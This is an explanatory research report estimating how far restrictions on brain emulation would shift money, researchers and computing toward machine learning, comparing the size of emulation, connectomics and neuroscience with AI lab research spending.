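# How much restrictions on brain emulation would redirect effort toward other forms of AI

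## Why might restricting brain emulation push work toward other AI?

Brain emulation means reproducing a brain in software. Researchers map the brain's parts and connections, measure how those parts behave, and build a computer model that goes through the same internal steps. Nobody has done this for a human brain, and even the best models of worms and flies are incomplete. Some philosophers still worry that a faithful emulation of a brain that can suffer might suffer too, and that it would be easy to copy. A few of them want governments to halt or license the research before anyone builds such an emulation.

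One objection to halting brain emulation is that its money, researchers and computers might move to machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities by adjusting its internal settings to fit large amounts of data. If AI built this way is harder to align, meaning harder to give the goals its makers intended, then a rule meant to prevent suffering could raise the chance of a catastrophe. The increase in work on other AI caused by such a rule is called the substitution effect. Its size depends a good deal on what the rule forbids.

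### Emulation, de novo AI and what lies between

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. An emulation produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation imitates what the brain does without working the same way. The report's example of a simulation is a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) trained on one person's diary. It would write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. It is an open question whether an emulation needs to model only neurons and their connections or molecules as well.

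The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011 to reproduce in software all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes how the project put an early version into a Lego robot in 2014, with sonar sensors replacing the worm's sense of touch and electric motors replacing its muscles. The robot stopped when its "nose" was stimulated and moved forward or back when its touch sensors were triggered, though nobody had programmed it to do either. There is still no full emulation. Money was short, but Birch sees a deeper obstacle in how much the worm's connectome leaves out. This map of which neurons connect to which has been available since the 1980s, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is or how experience changes it. Some of the worm's steering even depends on processing inside a single neuron.

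De novo AI is AI that engineers design and train from scratch, without copying any particular brain. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, used the phrase to distinguish it from emulation because the two may use very different amounts of energy. A de novo system can work directly on high-level representations without simulating billions of neural firings. The language models behind today's chatbots are the obvious example, and nearly all de novo AI now comes from machine learning.

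Brain-inspired AI falls between brain emulation and AI that isn't based on the brain. It borrows principles found in brains without copying any particular one. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes AI based partly on the human brain as "a partial brain emulation", while Eth, in a 2017 paper, treats brain-inspired AI as a separate route to human-level AI. One example is a program built around a "global workspace", an arrangement that some neuroscientists think explains consciousness. Information from the senses and memory competes to enter a central store, which sends what it receives to the rest of the system. A rule against emulation might or might not cover such a program, and researchers who lost their jobs because of the rule could easily switch to this kind of work.

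### Why emulations are candidates for sentience

Sentience is the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. Since nobody has a settled theory of it, Birch asks whether a system is a "sentience candidate", meaning that its sentience is a realistic enough possibility that ignoring it would be irresponsible. On present evidence, Birch counts insects, fish and mice as candidates, but not *C. elegans*. Birch argues that a neuron-by-neuron emulation of a mouse must also count as a candidate if it shows the same behaviour that made biologists take mouse sentience seriously. Birch accepts that sentience could depend on events too small for the emulation to capture, but holds that we should not gamble on that.

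Emulations also avoid a problem that makes chatbots' reports weak evidence of feeling. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so its reports of pain may only reflect that writing. Birch calls this the gaming problem. An emulated mouse has not learned from such writing, and anything that would be evidence of pain in a mouse is also evidence of pain in its emulation.

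A thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers supports the same conclusion. A surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about colours or pain. If their experience changed drastically, they would fail to notice, which is hard to believe. The argument favours functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do rather than what they are made of. Functionalism is popular but not dominant. In a 2020 survey, about 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards it as an account of consciousness.

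Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave an 88% chance that brain simulations (a category that includes emulations) could in principle have experiences, and a 70% chance that machine-learning systems could. But when asked which would have experiences first, respondents gave a median of 50% to machine learning and 15% to brain simulations. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably favours people who take digital minds seriously, which may inflate all of these figures, though it does less to explain why the order changed. A rule that restricted only emulation would therefore not apply to the systems these experts expect to have experiences first, even though it would cover those they think most likely to be capable of having them.

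### What a restriction might forbid

The best-known proposal, from Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021), is a global ban until 2050 on any work that aims to produce "synthetic phenomenology" (conscious experience in machines) or "indirectly and knowingly risks" producing it. Metzinger argues that without a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, nobody can calculate the risk of creating suffering on a vast scale, and that running incalculable risks of that size is unethical. Further research into artificial suffering could end the ban early or extend it. Caviola and Saad's respondents were divided on a similar pause, on creating digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour.

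Metzinger's text does not single out emulation, though in practice it might come close. Birch considered two ways to define the scope of such a ban and found problems with both. If lawmakers restrict only research with a clear path to sentience, the ban covers neuron-by-neuron emulation, the artificial evolution of virtual nervous systems, and small programs built to satisfy a theory of consciousness, but not language models. If they include language models, it covers virtually the whole AI industry. The word "knowingly" favors the narrower reading, because most AI researchers, Birch suspects, do not believe they are risking artificial sentience at all, whereas a laboratory that sets out to copy a mouse brain would struggle to claim the same.

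Birch leans towards licensing, the milder option. A company that tries to create a sentience candidate, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so, would need a licence and would have to sign up to a code of practice. Birch suggests the code might require a written case for the work, review by an independent panel, prompt publication of any behaviour that would suggest sentience in an animal, and openness about how many candidate systems the work produces. The scheme is modelled on British law on animal experiments. Because a licence is so much less burdensome than a ban, Birch is willing to apply the requirement widely, perhaps to the entire industry.

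A government could also adopt narrower rules, such as refusing to fund emulation while leaving private work alone, or banning emulations above a certain size while still allowing brains to be scanned and mapped. A ban on running emulations would affect only the last stage of the work, so connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, could continue as a branch of neuroscience. Some advocates would rather steer research than prohibit it. *Against making up our conscious minds* argues for differential technology development, the slowing of risky technologies relative to protective ones, and applies it to brain emulation and to the science of how brains produce consciousness.

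No country appears to have adopted any of these rules. In August 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body that had even a plan for digital minds, and they noted that the European Union's AI Act does not address digital minds. That check is more than a year old. It also concerned plans for conscious machines in general, so they could have missed a small national rule on research funding.

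### The substitution argument in five steps

With those rules in view, the objection can be laid out as a chain of premises.

1. The rule binds emulation more tightly than it binds machine learning.
2. The money, people and computing power that it blocks move to other work and do not simply wait for the rule to end.
3. A substantial share of them moves to de novo AI.
4. Their arrival makes de novo AI advance faster.
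5. Faster de novo AI, or the loss of emulation as an alternative to it, raises misalignment risk: the chance that advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the rule. It holds for a narrow moratorium, a funding ban or a ban on running emulations. It fails for a licensing scheme that covers every AI company on equal terms, so the argument doesn't apply to such a scheme. Narrow restrictions are more likely, however, for commercial reasons. Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems and immense value in language models, so a legislature looking for something to restrict would find emulation much easier to give up.

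The fifth premise includes two mechanisms, faster de novo AI and the loss of an alternative, which should be considered separately. Faster de novo AI depends on all of steps two to four, because people have to change fields and their work has to make a difference in the new one. The loss of an alternative can happen without any of those steps. If emulation would otherwise have arrived before advanced de novo AI, and would have been the safer of the two to have first, then a ban does harm even if no emulation researcher moves into AI.

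No published work appears to set out all five premises as an objection to restricting emulation, or to quantify the result. Parts of the argument have been published. Eth argues that it would be better to get whole brain emulation before de novo AI than after, which supports the half of the fifth premise about losing an alternative but does not address diverted resources. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also discuss safety policy for emulation, but they weigh open against closed development. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists reasons for and against speeding the technology up, and says its writers know of nobody working full time on whether people should be pursuing it.

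The closest thing to a worked example of substitution runs in the opposite direction, from other AI to emulation. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine that AI causes a string of disasters in the late 2030s and that governments respond by banning any model more advanced than a fictional "GPT-7". The ban does not cover emulation. By 2080 emulation has become the most promising path to AGI, meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at nearly all economically valuable work, and a leading company is preparing to emulate a human brain. The story is meant to introduce an ethical problem, not to make a forecast, but it shows how banning one kind of AI can make another more attractive. However, emulation in the story also has about four decades to catch up, helped by steady advances in brain imaging that the ban did not cause.

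A restriction might also slow other AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any serious emulation project will produce partial emulations long before a whole one, and that AI developers will use them for their own purposes. On that view, a restriction would deprive machine learning of ideas. Any estimate of the substitution effect is therefore gross, and the net effect is smaller by the amount of this loss.

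### The estimate as a product

The diversion half of the argument has a simple arithmetical form:

timeline shift = *R* × *d* × *e*

Here *R* is the amount of resources the rule blocks, which cannot exceed the size of the emulation field. The diversion share *d* is the fraction of those resources that ends up in de novo AI. The last factor, *e*, is how much sooner a given level of AI capability arrives for each extra dollar or researcher. Multiplying the timeline shift by the additional misalignment risk per month of lost time gives the change in risk.

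Suppose, for illustration, that a rule blocks $100 million in emulation funding, that a fifth of the money goes to de novo AI instead, and that every extra billion dollars spent there brings advanced AI forward by one month. Advanced AI would then arrive 0.02 months sooner, or about 15 hours. If all the money moved, the shift would be about three days. The share diverted cannot exceed 100%, so if the field is small, the shift will be small wherever its people go. The estimate therefore starts with the size of the field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

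The effect per unit has no such limit. A single researcher with the right idea could in principle contribute more than a billion dollars of funding, so a small field guarantees a small effect only if its members would be about as productive in machine learning as the people already there. The factors may also be linked. A ban on running emulations would block less work than a ban on the whole field, but the people it blocked would be the modellers and programmers, whose skills probably transfer best. Because the three factors are multiplied together, an error of up to a factor of three in each could make the product wrong by a factor of 27, though in practice some of the errors would offset one another.

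The effect of losing emulation as an alternative needs a separate calculation, because it does not depend on anyone changing fields. This effect equals the reduction in the chance that emulation comes first, multiplied by the difference in misalignment risk between a world where emulation comes first and one where de novo AI does. If emulation had a 1% chance of coming first and the rule eliminated that chance, even a 20-percentage-point difference in risk would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall misalignment risk.

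## How large is brain emulation beside machine learning?

*R*, the resources that a rule blocks, depends on how broadly one defines the field. Researchers who work directly on emulation rely on laboratories that map neurons and simulate circuits for other reasons, and those laboratories belong to a much larger science of how brains process information. A ban on public funding could extend beyond emulation if officials decided that mapping a mouse's brain was a step towards emulating it. No legislature is likely to outlaw the study of how brains compute, but the resources devoted to it are the most that even a very badly drafted rule could block.

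### Work aimed at emulation itself

Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 500 people is an upper limit. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of their findings, says that everyone in the world who works specifically on emulation could fit in a single workshop room, which suggests closer to a hundred people. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives a figure of a few hundred. The number is probably between 100 and 500, depending on how one counts part-time researchers, such as a doctoral student who spends half the week on a worm model.

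Nobody seems to have published a budget for this group, but its funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. As a rough check, two or three hundred people at $100,000 each, a plausible average for a field full of doctoral students, would cost $20–30 million. Five hundred people at $200,000 each would cost $100 million. The true figure should fall between $10 million and $100 million a year, so the $100 million in the earlier worked example was generous for one year of dedicated funding.

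Private funding is the hardest part to track. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Philip Shiu, who led work on the best-known model of a fruit fly's brain, holds equity in Eon Systems, a start-up that works on emulation. One large investment in such a company could push the yearly total to or past the top of the range.

The fly model also takes little computing power to run. According to Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a modern laptop can comfortably run a brain of that size. Shiu's group built the model from the published wiring diagram of the fly's brain and gave each digital neuron a simple rule for when to fire. When they sent artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons, the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model is a long way from a complete fly, since it cannot fly or learn, and the researchers silenced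 most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

Larger brains need more hardware, though not much by the standards of AI. Schons estimates that a mouse brain built from the simplest possible neurons would run on about 20 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, and a human brain on about 20,000. In the biggest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. They had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron five to ten times fewer connections than a real one has. Communication between the GPUs was so slow that simulating five minutes of brain time took about ten hours.

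That run used about 140,000 GPU-hours, the same as 16 GPUs working for a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and finances of AI companies, gives a rate of roughly $2 an hour per chip for Anthropic's rentals in 2024 (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). At that rate, the run would have cost about $280,000. The actual cost was probably lower, because the Fudan team's chips were weaker than the ones Anthropic rented.

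More chips would not help much, because the field is short of data. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain, and the best recordings of *C. elegans* capture only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes at a time. Without such recordings, modellers don't know the right values for the thousands of parameters in each digital neuron. Emulation money therefore goes mainly to laboratory staff and microscopes. If a tenth of it went to computing, which is probably too high an estimate, the whole field would have the use of 60 to 600 modern AI chips.

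### Connectomics and brain simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that adding people in the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software raises the headcount to at most about 5,000. They give no lower bound, but 1,000 seems reasonable. There is no published total for funding, so we have to use project budgets instead.

The fruit fly has been the field's main success. In October 2024, researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, from a female with about 140,000 neurons. A map of a male followed in late 2025 and also covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Reconstruction costs about $100 per neuron for small animals, down from $16,500 for the first worm in the 1980s. At that rate, mapping the female's brain would cost about $14 million, and the male's map would cost somewhat more. Schons expects another fly map to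 cost a few hundred thousand dollars once software can do nearly all the checking.

A wiring diagram alone leaves out how the neurons behave, so modellers most want a wiring diagram and a recording of neural activity from the same animal. Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google have spent more than $10 million since 2019, or perhaps $2 million a year, on one such dataset. They recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish while it performed simple tasks, then sliced and imaged its brain.

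Budgets could become large at the scale of a mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost and time needed to map all 70 million of a mouse's neurons. It put imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons, would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole job could take 17 years.

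Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years might be enough, though the same essay also puts a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. Most of the saving comes from PATHFINDER, a Google program trained to recognize what real neurons look like and reject implausible joins. It cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would bring Wellcome's $7–21 billion proofreading estimate down to roughly $90–260 million. With Wellcome's imaging costs added back, the total is $290–560 million. Reaching $100 million would also require cheaper imaging, possibly through expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes.

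These estimates assume that PATHFINDER works as well on a whole mouse brain as on today's samples, the largest of which is about a cubic millimetre. At today's price of about $1,000 per mouse neuron, proofreading alone would cost $70 billion for a whole brain. If the cheaper estimates are right, a mouse map would cost $20–110 million a year over five years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a more gradual programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and by 2033 to build what a complete map would need.

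Brain simulation has had large budgets before. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, received about €1 billion over a decade, or €100 million a year. It took over some of the goals of the Swiss Blue Brain Project, which had set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. Blue Brain published models of parts of a rat's brain, the largest with 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the number in the whole brain.

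Together, these projects suggest that connectomics and brain simulation cost at least $100 million a year. If all 5,000 people worked on them full time at $100,000 each, the total would be $500 million a year. Many work on them only part of the time, so $500 million is a sensible upper limit.

Connectomics uses AI chips more than simulation does. In 2022, tracing the neurons in a scan of a whole mouse brain would have taken 1,000 GPUs 226 years. Better algorithms and faster chips have cut that to a year or two, but even one year on 1,000 GPUs is more than 60 times the computing used in the Fudan run. If we again assume that a tenth of the budget goes to computing, connectomics and simulation together would use about 600 to 3,000 modern chips.

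### The wider science of how brains compute

Estimates for the widest group range from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest figure comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience, excluding research on diseases, at an average of roughly $0.5 billion a year over 20 years. In the *Guide*, Schons cites the same project for a figure of about $8 billion over the past ten years, or $0.8 billion a year. Both can be right if, of the $10 billion spent over 20 years, $2 billion came in the first decade and $8 billion in the second. The $0.8 billion figure is the better measure of the field's current size. Schons points out that Apple spent about 25 times the $8 billion on research and development over a similar period.

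Even $0.8 billion may be too low. The NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which pays for new ways to record and map neural circuits, received $429 million for the 2026 fiscal year (Cummings, 2026). If most of that counted as basic neuroscience, one American programme would make up about half of that world total, which is hard to believe.

A broader definition that includes systems neuroscience (the study of how circuits produce perception and behaviour), computational neuroscience, connectomics and the biophysics of single cells gives a total of perhaps $1–2 billion. A looser standard for what bears on computation, which includes more laboratories that study memory or vision for their own sake, gives $2–4 billion. All neuroscience receives around $30 billion a year, but most of this pays for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and neither emulation nor AI draws much on that research.

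A range of $0.8 billion to $4 billion therefore seems right, with $1–2 billion most likely. At $100,000 a person, that would employ 8,000 to 40,000 people. As a partial check, only a few thousand laboratories worldwide produce the recordings and tissue maps that brain models need, according to Schons. At five to ten people each, they would employ between 10,000 and a few tens of thousands of people. A tenth of the budget would buy about 5,000 to 23,000 modern AI chips.

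Public funding for this science already varies by more than a ban on dedicated emulation would remove. The NIH BRAIN Initiative draws on the ordinary budgets of ten NIH institutes and on a supplement that Congress created in 2016 and set to end in 2026, as its *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains. The end of the supplement was due to cost the programme $195 million in fiscal 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That is about twice the highest estimate of world spending on emulation. A group of 150 organisations asked Congress to make up the loss with a budget of $468 million.

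### What AI companies spend on research

The most familiar figures for AI spending are the least suitable for this comparison. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' guidance for the full year adds up to $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also puts the total above $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

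These sums are at least 7,000 times the budget for emulation. But much of the money has nothing to do with AI research. It pays for data centres that run chatbots, rank adverts and host other companies' software, and Amazon's share includes warehouses. The buildings and chips will also last for years, while a laboratory's annual grant goes mostly on that year's salaries. Researchers and grants that moved from emulation to machine learning would go toward building better models, so emulation should be compared with that effort.

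AI companies use computing to develop models, which includes research and training, and to run finished models for customers, which is called inference. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so development made up more than two thirds of the total. By 2025 the company's cloud bill had risen to $16.3 billion, and development's share had fallen to about half. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development and $2.7 billion on inference that year, so development made up 60% of its total.

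There are no comparable splits for 2026, but the totals are much larger. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing that year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's third-quarter spending works out to more than $100 million a day, which is more than emulation researchers are likely to receive in a year.

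If development takes 40–60% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing spending in 2026, OpenAI would spend $20–30 billion on it. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, and its computing costs have been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would spend about $27 billion in 2026, including $11–16 billion on development. The two companies would together spend $31–46 billion on development.

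At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had a little under half of the computing used by the five leading American and British labs. The other three are Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. If those three divide their computing similarly and pay similar prices for it, all five together spend about $60–100 billion a year on developing models. The assumption about prices is shaky because Google and Meta own their data centres and design some of their own chips, but it's unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two.

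Salaries and spending by Chinese companies, smaller AI firms and universities would add to this. A world total of $100–200 billion for AI research and development is plausible, so the comparison uses a range of $60 billion to $200 billion.

The same gap appears in the cost of single projects. Schons estimates, with large error bars, that a first convincing emulation would cost around $100 million for a brain with under a million neurons and about $1 billion for a mouse brain. Anthropic spends about $1 billion on computing every nine or ten days. A first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars, roughly as much as building one large AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion to build.

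### Chips and researchers in machine learning

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading AI lab was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, for a total of about 6.1 million.

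OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its capacity over time. It reported capacity in electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converted the power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave almost the same number of chips, 1.6 million.

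Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. The figure gets some support from two large Amazon data centre sites, which probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents chips from Google and others. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are uncertain because outsiders can't see how each parent company divides its chips between its lab and its other businesses. DeepMind could have anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

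If the five labs used about half of their computing for research and training, as OpenAI did, they had about 3 million H100-equivalents for this at the end of 2025. Their fleets have grown a lot since then. OpenAI planned to triple its computing budget in 2026, and if all five labs did the same, they would have about 9 million H100-equivalents for research and training by the end of the year.

The world has far more AI chips than these labs use. Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the global stock tripled during that year. If Nvidia's total tripled in 2026, it would reach about 40 million. The chips outside the leading labs run recommendation systems, cloud services and smaller AI projects, so it is more cautious to compare brain emulation with the labs' research chips than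 with the global stock.

Brain simulations use much less of an H100's computing capacity than language models do, because they spend most of their time moving data rather than calculating. This hardly matters for the substitution argument, because a chip that restrictions freed from brain simulation would run at its normal speed when used to train an AI model.

Researchers are harder to count than chips because the labs rarely say how many they employ. Their number can be estimated indirectly from revenue per employee, which Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Both companies had annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. If each had $30 billion, Anthropic would have about 2,100 employees and OpenAI about 4,600. Many of them work in sales, support, law or policy. If between a third and a half develop models, the two companies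 together have roughly 2,200 to 3,400 researchers and research engineers.

The other three labs combined probably have at least as many, and Google DeepMind alone may have several thousand. A total of 5,000 to 15,000 for all five seems reasonable, though it is the least certain of the machine-learning figures.

### How far apart the fields are

The table divides each machine-learning figure by the corresponding figure for brain research. Money is yearly spending, and compute is the number of H100-equivalents in use. The machine-learning figures for people and compute cover the five leading labs. The compute figures for brain research all assume a tenth of the budget goes to computing.

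| Part of brain research | Measure | Size | Machine-learning research | Low ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated emulation | Money | $10–100 million | $60–200 billion | 600 | 20,000 |
| Dedicated emulation | People | 100–500 | 5,000–15,000 | 10 | 150 |
| Dedicated emulation | Compute | 60–600 | 3–9 million | 5,000 | 150,000 |
| Connectomics and simulation | Money | $100–500 million | $60–200 billion | 120 | 2,000 |
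| Connectomics and simulation | People | 1,000–5,000 | 5,000–15,000 | 1 | 15 |
| Connectomics and simulation | Compute | 600–3,000 | 3–9 million | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Computation-related neuroscience | Money | $0.8–4 billion | $60–200 billion | 15 | 250 |
| Computation-related neuroscience | People | 10,000–40,000 | 5,000–15,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Computation-related neuroscience | Compute | 5,000–23,000 | 3–9 million | 130 | 1,800 |

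Each low ratio is the smallest estimate for machine learning divided by the largest for brain research, and each high ratio is the largest estimate for machine learning divided by the smallest for brain research. The true ratios probably lie well inside these limits.

The gap in people is far smaller than the gap in money or compute. Machine learning has at least 600 times the money of dedicated emulation and 5,000 times the chips, but perhaps only 10 to 150 times the researchers. This is because AI companies spend so much on hardware. Their development budgets are roughly $4 million to $20 million per researcher, mostly for computing, while an emulation researcher costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year. The wider science of how brains compute may even employ more people than the five labs do.

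The table understates the number of people in machine learning because it leaves out universities and all but five companies. If the true number were ten times as high, machine learning would have 100 to 1,500 times as many people as dedicated emulation. Both ends of that range are still well below the corresponding ratios for money.

If all the money for dedicated emulation went to AI research, AI research budgets would grow by less than 0.2%. If 500 emulation researchers joined the leading labs, those labs would have 3% to 10% more researchers.

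## What share of the blocked effort would move to machine learning?

Some emulation researchers would leave for AI companies even if no government restricted their work, and nobody can blame those moves on a rule. The diversion share is therefore a difference:

*d* = (share that goes into AI with the rule) − (share that would have gone into AI without it)

Effort that moves to brain-inspired AI counts here, because someone who designs a brain-inspired program for a company advances AI in much the same way as the company's other engineers. Effort that moves to AI safety research doesn't count, since more of that research should lower misalignment risk. Money, people and computing power need separate estimates because they move for different reasons.

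### What the rule would stop

A ban on running emulations would stop only the modelling, the last stage of the work. Laboratories would go on preserving, slicing and imaging brain tissue, because medical researchers and other biologists use the same methods. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, and he now wants to apply the technology across biology (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026). He also contributed to Zanichelli and colleagues' report on emulation, so even scientists close to the field would have plenty of other work.

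Some of the modelling would also continue. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* requires a minimal emulation to cover nearly all of a brain's neurons, and defines a "whole brain" as at least 95% of them. A law that copied this threshold would let a laboratory model 90% of a fly's brain. Lawmakers who worried about suffering would probably set a lower threshold, since nobody has shown that an emulation needs the last tenth of the neurons to suffer. But unless they banned all circuit modelling, people who study one region of a mouse's cortex could continue their work.

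A ban on public funding would leave private funding in place. Neuroscientists get about 60% of their funding from governments, according to The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), which surveyed only 33 neuroscientists. The share could be quite different for emulation, because start-ups also work on it. Scientists could also reword their applications. A group that maps a fly's brain to emulate it could apply the following year to make the same map for a study of feeding, with the same staff and microscope. A start-up that has promised its investors an emulation would find it harder to change its stated purpose.

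A narrow rule would therefore most affect the people who build and run whole-brain models. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 100 to 500 dedicated researchers by job. If half of them build models or write software, a ban on running emulations would affect 50 to 250 people, while a moratorium on all dedicated work would affect all of them.

### Where blocked effort could go

Only two of the eight likely destinations count towards the diversion share.

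| Destination | Who or what would most easily go there | Counts towards *d*? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted neuroscience | Microscopists, specialists in neural recording, most public grants | No |
| Medicine | Tissue specialists, health funders | No |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Specialists in neural recording and signal processing | No |
| Emulation in other countries | Founders, donors, researchers free to move | No |
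| Brain-inspired AI | Modellers, connectomics specialists, investors | Yes |
| Mainstream machine learning | Image-software engineers, programmers, chips | Yes |
| AI safety work | Modellers used to analysing networks, some donors | No |
| Nowhere | Unspent donations, people who retire or wait for the rule to end | No |

How much of the blocked effort moves abroad depends on how many countries adopt the rule. A Chinese university ran the largest brain simulation so far, and a rule only in America or Europe would not have stopped it. A restriction can also bring new money into the same field from elsewhere. After the United States limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, California's voters approved $3 billion for it. A global ban like Metzinger's would keep the effort from moving abroad and so increase the share that goes to AI.

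Work on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the nervous system or send signals into it, may absorb more people than it once did. The vast majority of neuroscientists polled by The Transmitter for *How will the field's relationship to industry change over the next decade?* (2025) expected closer ties with industry, citing advances in human neurotechnology and interest in brain-inspired AI.

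Individual jobs are hard to classify as either AI safety or other AI work. *Now hiring* (Jones, 2025) describes neuroscience as a close fit with two things that AI companies are working on, energy efficiency and interpretability. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's decisions, and it may help people notice when a model has the wrong goals. A modeller who took an interpretability job might therefore reduce misalignment risk. Nobody knows how many would take one, so the estimates below assume that most recruits would work on making AI more capable or cheaper.

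### Which skills transfer

Image segmentation transfers best to machine learning, because the best programs for tracing neurons through microscope images already use it. The engineers who write these programs hardly need to change fields, and some already work at Google, which built PATHFINDER.

Simulation code transfers well too. The main limits on simulating a large brain are now memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Engineers who train language models across thousands of chips face the same limits. The equations for a firing neuron are much less useful to them, though the mathematical training behind those equations still helps.

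Wet-lab skills barely transfer to machine learning. An AI company has little use for someone who can operate on a zebrafish or stain tissue for an electron microscope, unless it runs its own neuroscience laboratory.

Even neuroscientists interested in AI often lack training in it. *Trainees' perspectives and recommendations for catalyzing the next generation of NeuroAI researchers* (Luppi, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 106 students, postdocs and junior industry researchers who described themselves as working between neuroscience and AI. About a third (32%) had no formal training in AI, and another 34% had taken some courses or had expert mentoring but held no degree in it. One in five said that their lack of AI training or credentials greatly hindered their work. The paper also cites evidence that only about 15% of neuroscience doctoral programmes require coding. People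 who build brain models are surely better programmers than the average neuroscientist, but judging by these figures, many of their laboratory colleagues probably could not switch quickly to machine learning.

The two fields have also grown apart. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo describes how they diverged and asks where they might still meet. This hinders a career change less than one might think, because an AI company can hire a neuroscientist for general ability. At New York University, Aldo Battista studied how the brain makes subjective choices, such as what to have for dinner. In September 2025, Battista joined Meta to work on the neural networks that recommend social media posts.

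### What it takes to redirect a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the best evidence on how readily scientists change topic. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a topic it has chosen and invites applications. Myers used an algorithm to score how similar the wording of each call was to a scientist's earlier publications. The score was higher if both often used the same rare terms. He estimated how this similarity, the money on offer and the likely number of competitors affected scientists' decisions to apply.

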